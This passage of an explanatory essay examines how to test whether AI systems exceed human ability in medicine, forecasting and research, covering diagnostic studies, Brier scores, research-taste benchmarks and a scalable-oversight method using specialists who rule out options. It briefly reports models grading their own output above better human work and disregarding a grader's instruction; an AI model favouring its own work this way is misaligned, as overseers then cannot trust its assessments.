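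That method also guards against ambiguous questions by checking whether experts disagree on the answers. This check is less useful beyond the human level, where experts may disagree because a question is vague or because it is too hard for them. This is Marro's fourth condition, and adding human contestants doesn't remove it.

Romero (2026) warns in *Measuring Above-Human Intelligence* that "human level" is often misleading when the people tested come from a narrow group. Test organisers might therefore need several human entries, such as a student, a professor and a team with computers.

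Human entrants would also be slow and expensive. Marro and colleagues needed about 90 hours of human work just to rule on 186 disputed claims, including those from earlier trials. A mathematician who needed five hours for each of the 352 questions would take about a working year to answer them all. By then the models in the contest would probably be out of date, though their ratings could still be used to compare the mathematician with newer models that had competed against them.

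## Medicine, forecasting and research: judging answers without a quick check

People can rarely check a diagnosis, forecast or research plan quickly, whereas a computer can check a formal proof and a critic can sometimes refute a long answer with one counterexample. A patient's illness may become clear within days, a forecaster has to wait for the event, and researchers may never agree which of two plans was better.

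### Diagnosing patients from their files

On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with general physicians. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the company's account of an earlier version, describes a virtual panel of physicians with different approaches, all played by language models. In the new study, the system and the human doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results:

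| Cases | Number | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 304 | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| More typical emergency cases | 325 | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The examiners already had an answer for every case. The journal's cases are teaching exercises that end with a diagnosis, often confirmed by a biopsy or laboratory test. For the emergency cases, the answer was the diagnosis in the hospital's records, which is less reliable. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases and corrected the diagnosis in 13, or 18%. If the unreviewed cases contain errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82% on them, and MAI-DxO's 80.3% could be close to the highest possible score. But the clinicians may have reviewed the most doubtful cases, and some of their corrections may have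 been too small to affect a grade.

The simulation also left out much of a doctor's work. Everything happened in writing, so nobody had to notice that a patient looked grey or was hiding something. If a file didn't contain the answer to a question, the software playing the patient could make one up. The emergency cases covered only admitted patients who had a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. Emergency doctors also see people with nothing seriously wrong, and a system that finds an illness in everyone would do much worse with them.

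The human baseline was general physicians working alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) made a similar criticism of the earlier version, which scored 85.5% on the same 304 cases while 21 physicians scored 20%. Those physicians couldn't use textbooks or ask colleagues. The physicians in the new study could use reference materials, which may be why they scored higher, but they still couldn't ask colleagues.

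Most of the system's ability seems to come from the language model, not the panel. GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, as UA.News also reports. The panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of tests from $8,400 to about $5,400 per case.

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a separate study in *Science* in April that included real emergency department patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes one patient with inflammation around the heart. An OpenAI model correctly suggested that the cause was lupus, an immune disease mentioned in the patient's records. In the study, the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Microsoft now plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to its system directly. None of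 the published results shows that patients recovered more often because of a machine's diagnosis.

### A cancer that doctors can't see yet

Manheim imagines a system that can see a cancer on a scan that looks clear to every doctor. A test scored against the doctors' diagnoses would count the system's correct answer as an error.

Suppose doctors find cancer on 20 of 1,000 scans, and the system marks the same 20 and 10 more. The doctors count the extra 10 as false alarms. A year later, doctors can see cancer in 8 of those 10 patients. Some of the cancers might have started after the scan, so the tester also needs to follow the 970 people the system cleared. If only 3 of them develop cancer, the system almost certainly detected signs of cancer that the doctors missed. The follow-up also shows how far the system leads at this one task, since it caught 28 of the 31 cancers and the doctors caught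 20.

Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to go back and check. Old scans could make checking easier, because hospitals already have records of what happened to many of the patients. The tester would only have to make sure that the system had no access to those records.

Old records are less useful for judging treatments, because they only show what happened after the treatment a doctor chose. If the machine would have chosen another drug, nobody knows how the patient would have done on it. To find out, doctors would have to give the machine's choice to some patients and their own choice to others, preferably at random, and many would hesitate to prescribe something they thought was wrong.

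### How the Brier score works

In forecasting, waiting replaces the judge. Once an election is over, anyone can mark the forecasts, including people who couldn't have made them.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to do this in 1950. The Brier score of a forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. SepaRank's penalties use the same formula.

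Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.7, and it happens. Their scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, so the bolder forecaster does better. If it hadn't happened, the scores would have been 0.81 and 0.49.

One event can easily favour the worse forecaster. If the true chance was 0.7, the average scores to expect are

forecast of 0.9: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

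forecast of 0.7: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

The forecaster who said 0.7 has the better average score, although the other has a 70% chance of scoring better on any single question of this kind. Over many questions, forecasters get the best average by giving the probabilities they believe.

### How many questions it takes

Now suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and their average scores differ by 0.01. On individual questions the difference between them varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With *n* questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√*n*. By the usual 95% standard, a difference counts as clear if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so

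*n* = (1.96 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 384.2

The tester therefore needs about 385 questions. Even then, the test would detect a true difference of 0.01 only about half the time, because luck could make the measured difference smaller. To detect it 80% of the time, the tester would need about 785 questions. Both figures assume that the questions are independent. Fifty questions about the same election provide much less evidence than fifty about unrelated events.

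A superintelligence might have only a small lead over people in forecasting, because chance limits how well anyone can score. For example, nobody can average better than 0.25 on fair coin tosses, where lower scores are better. If people average 0.16 on a set of questions, and chance makes 0.15 the best possible average, no system could beat them by more than 0.01, however intelligent it was. Real forecasting questions also have a best possible average, but nobody knows what it is.

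### People against bots on Metaculus

In September 2026, AI systems took the first two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to both people and machines (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). No AI had won it before. The winner of a single contest with many entrants is usually lucky as well as skilled, so the result is stronger evidence that AI systems are among the best forecasters than that they are better than everyone else.

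Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a more direct comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

Metaculus usually calculates these points, which aren't Brier scores, by taking 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two forecasters gave to what happened. A 20-point lead is like giving the true outcome 61% when the other forecaster gives it 50%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%.

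The bots may be on course to surpass the professionals, or both teams may already be close to the best that anyone could do on questions like these. If the second explanation is right, future bots should also tie with the professionals, even if they are far better at everything else. Questions that leave more room for skill, such as those about events several years away, might then separate them. But a tester would have to wait years for the results, and by then the system would be long out of date.

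### Agreeing with experts about research

There is no set date on which everyone learns whether a research plan was good. A project may fail because the idea was bad or because the team was careless, and nobody finds out what the rejected projects would have achieved.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore uses expert preference as its standard. A model is shown two AI safety research proposals and predicts which one an experienced researcher rated higher. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

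Ten researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, they agreed with other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept the revised judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident, which raised agreement to 68%. Also requiring a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%.

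So 77% measures how often people agree on the clearer cases, not how often they are right. It is also slightly artificial, because it usually comes from comparing one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

With only 92 pairs, luck alone could explain Fable 5's result. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed, the luckiest would typically have scored about 60%. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, which suggests the result wasn't just luck. But a rerun in November showed no sign of a trend. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…* (2026) reports that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

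### Could disagreement with experts show superiority?

A model that disagreed with the experts might have better judgment than they do. To see what the scores can reveal, suppose the experts' labels are right with probability *q*, the model is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. With two options, they agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

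If two equally good researchers agree 77% of the time, this formula implies each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then agree with the labels 87% of the time, and Fable 5's 60% agreement would mean it was right only about 64% of the time.

But researchers who read the same papers may share the same mistakes. If a shared misconception made 40% of the labels wrong, a perfect judge would agree with them 60% of the time. Fable 5 could therefore have the same agreement figures with either mediocre or perfect judgment.

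Some evidence supports the less flattering explanation. Baig and colleagues told the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often did so anyway, which does not suggest superior judgment. When the researchers hid the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that shared a question.

About 17% of the disagreements between researchers arose because someone had misread a proposal, and a model that read more carefully could be right. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in new situations, and experiments might settle those. But 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. No experiment can show that one set of weights is correct, so a machine couldn't prove itself superior by choosing different weights.

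### Judging research by its results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) judges part of research ability by the results of experiments. It tests 20 models on eight problems from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test describes each experiment, a separate AI model writes and runs the code, and the model under test uses the results to choose the next experiment. It has five days, with no other limit on its reasoning, but only 40 hours on one computer chip.

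Twenty-four human experts worked with the same AI programmer and the same limits. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. If the baseline attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20 to reach the same score, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably ahead of these experts, though perhaps not by much. The comparison slightly favoured the experts, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged each model's runs but used the best human attempt.

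Once a model passes the expert's final score, the multiplier depends on how soon the model reached that score, and later gains do not change it. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing newer models with a strong older model as well as with people.

They also report how good each model's final result was relative to the expert's, regardless of how much computing it used. This measure has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 with no sign of speeding up, while the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The same experiments therefore support two different answers to how fast machines are pulling ahead of human researchers.

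The models' success here is consistent with their poor results on TASTE. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, picking ones with clear scores and quick feedback. Deciding which problems are worth solving is a different skill, which a 40-hour experiment can't measure.

### Grading models on an employer's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six models tasks drawn from its own work, where it knows what standard it wants, and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

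On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, a task on which two Claude models did as well as a contractor. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let them grade themselves.

This is good evidence that the models were worse than Epoch's staff at these tasks, provided the staff can recognise good work in their own field. The same method would be less reliable for judging a system better than the staff. If the system rightly ignored a finding that they thought important, they might mark it down, and they wouldn't learn that it was right unless later events proved it.

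### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sometimes an expert can't identify the right answer but can reject a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know what is making a patient ill but still be sure that it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to estimate how often an AI system is right.

Each question has *K* options, and each option belongs to one specialist. The tester picks a specialist at random and asks whether that specialist's option is correct. If the specialist says no, the tester rules out that option and checks whether the system chose it.

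Let *A* be the system's accuracy. When the system is right, it never chooses the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and each of those was equally likely to be the one ruled out. So the share of questions on which it chooses a ruled-out option is

*r* = (1 − *A*) / (*K* − 1)

which the tester can turn round to get

*A* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*r*

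If there are four options and the system chooses a ruled-out option on 20 of 300 questions, then *r* is 1/15 and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3/15, or 80%. The tester gets this figure without knowing the right answer to any of the 300 questions.

The estimate is less precise than one from a full answer key, because a wrong answer often escapes notice. To be equally precise, the tester needs

1 + (*K* − 2) / *A*

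times as many questions. With four options and an accuracy of 80%, that is 3.5 times as many. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many.

Yin and colleagues tried the method on several sets of questions that already had answer keys. They used 120 ruled-out options for the graduate-level science questions and 300 for each of the other sets. The last column gives the typical error of a single estimate.

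| Questions | Accuracy from the full key | Estimate from ruled-out options | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 92.7% | 92.7% | 2.7 points |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 78.0% | 77.0% | 8.0 points |
| Graduate-level science | 59.5% | 59.2% | 9.4 points |
| Mathematics | 44.2% | 48.4% | 7.7 points |

The estimates are averages of three runs, and some were more accurate than the typical error suggests. Combining them with a smaller number of ordinary answers made them more precise. The method worked poorly when the system had to match Japanese financial reports with 16 industries. On the original set of reports, the typical error was 16.5 points and the estimated accuracy was 10.8%.

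Yin and colleagues simulated the specialists' judgments in these experiments from the answer keys, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how well real cardiologists would do. The derivation also assumes that the tester picks specialists at random, that their fields don't overlap, and that the right answer is among the options. A new theory or an economic plan doesn't come with a list of options, though some open-ended problems can be given one. When a large piece of software fails, for example, the options are its parts, and the engineers responsible for each part can say whether the fault is in theirs.

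If each specialist could reliably say whether a different option was right, the tester could ask all of them and choose the option that got a yes. The method saves the experts much time and can assess a system that knows more than any one of them, but it can't go beyond what they know collectively.

The specialists' mistakes would hide a system's superiority, just as errors in an ordinary answer key do. Suppose 400 patients each have one of four diseases, and the tester sends each patient's file to one of the four specialists at random. About 100 files reach the specialist in the disease the patient has, who wrongly rules it out in 10 cases. The other 300 files reach specialists who correctly rule out the disease they specialise in. A perfect system would have chosen 10 of the 310 ruled-out options, so its accuracy under the formula would be about 90%. Some of those 10 patients might have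 the cancer that no doctor can see yet, and the tester would have to follow them for a year to find out.
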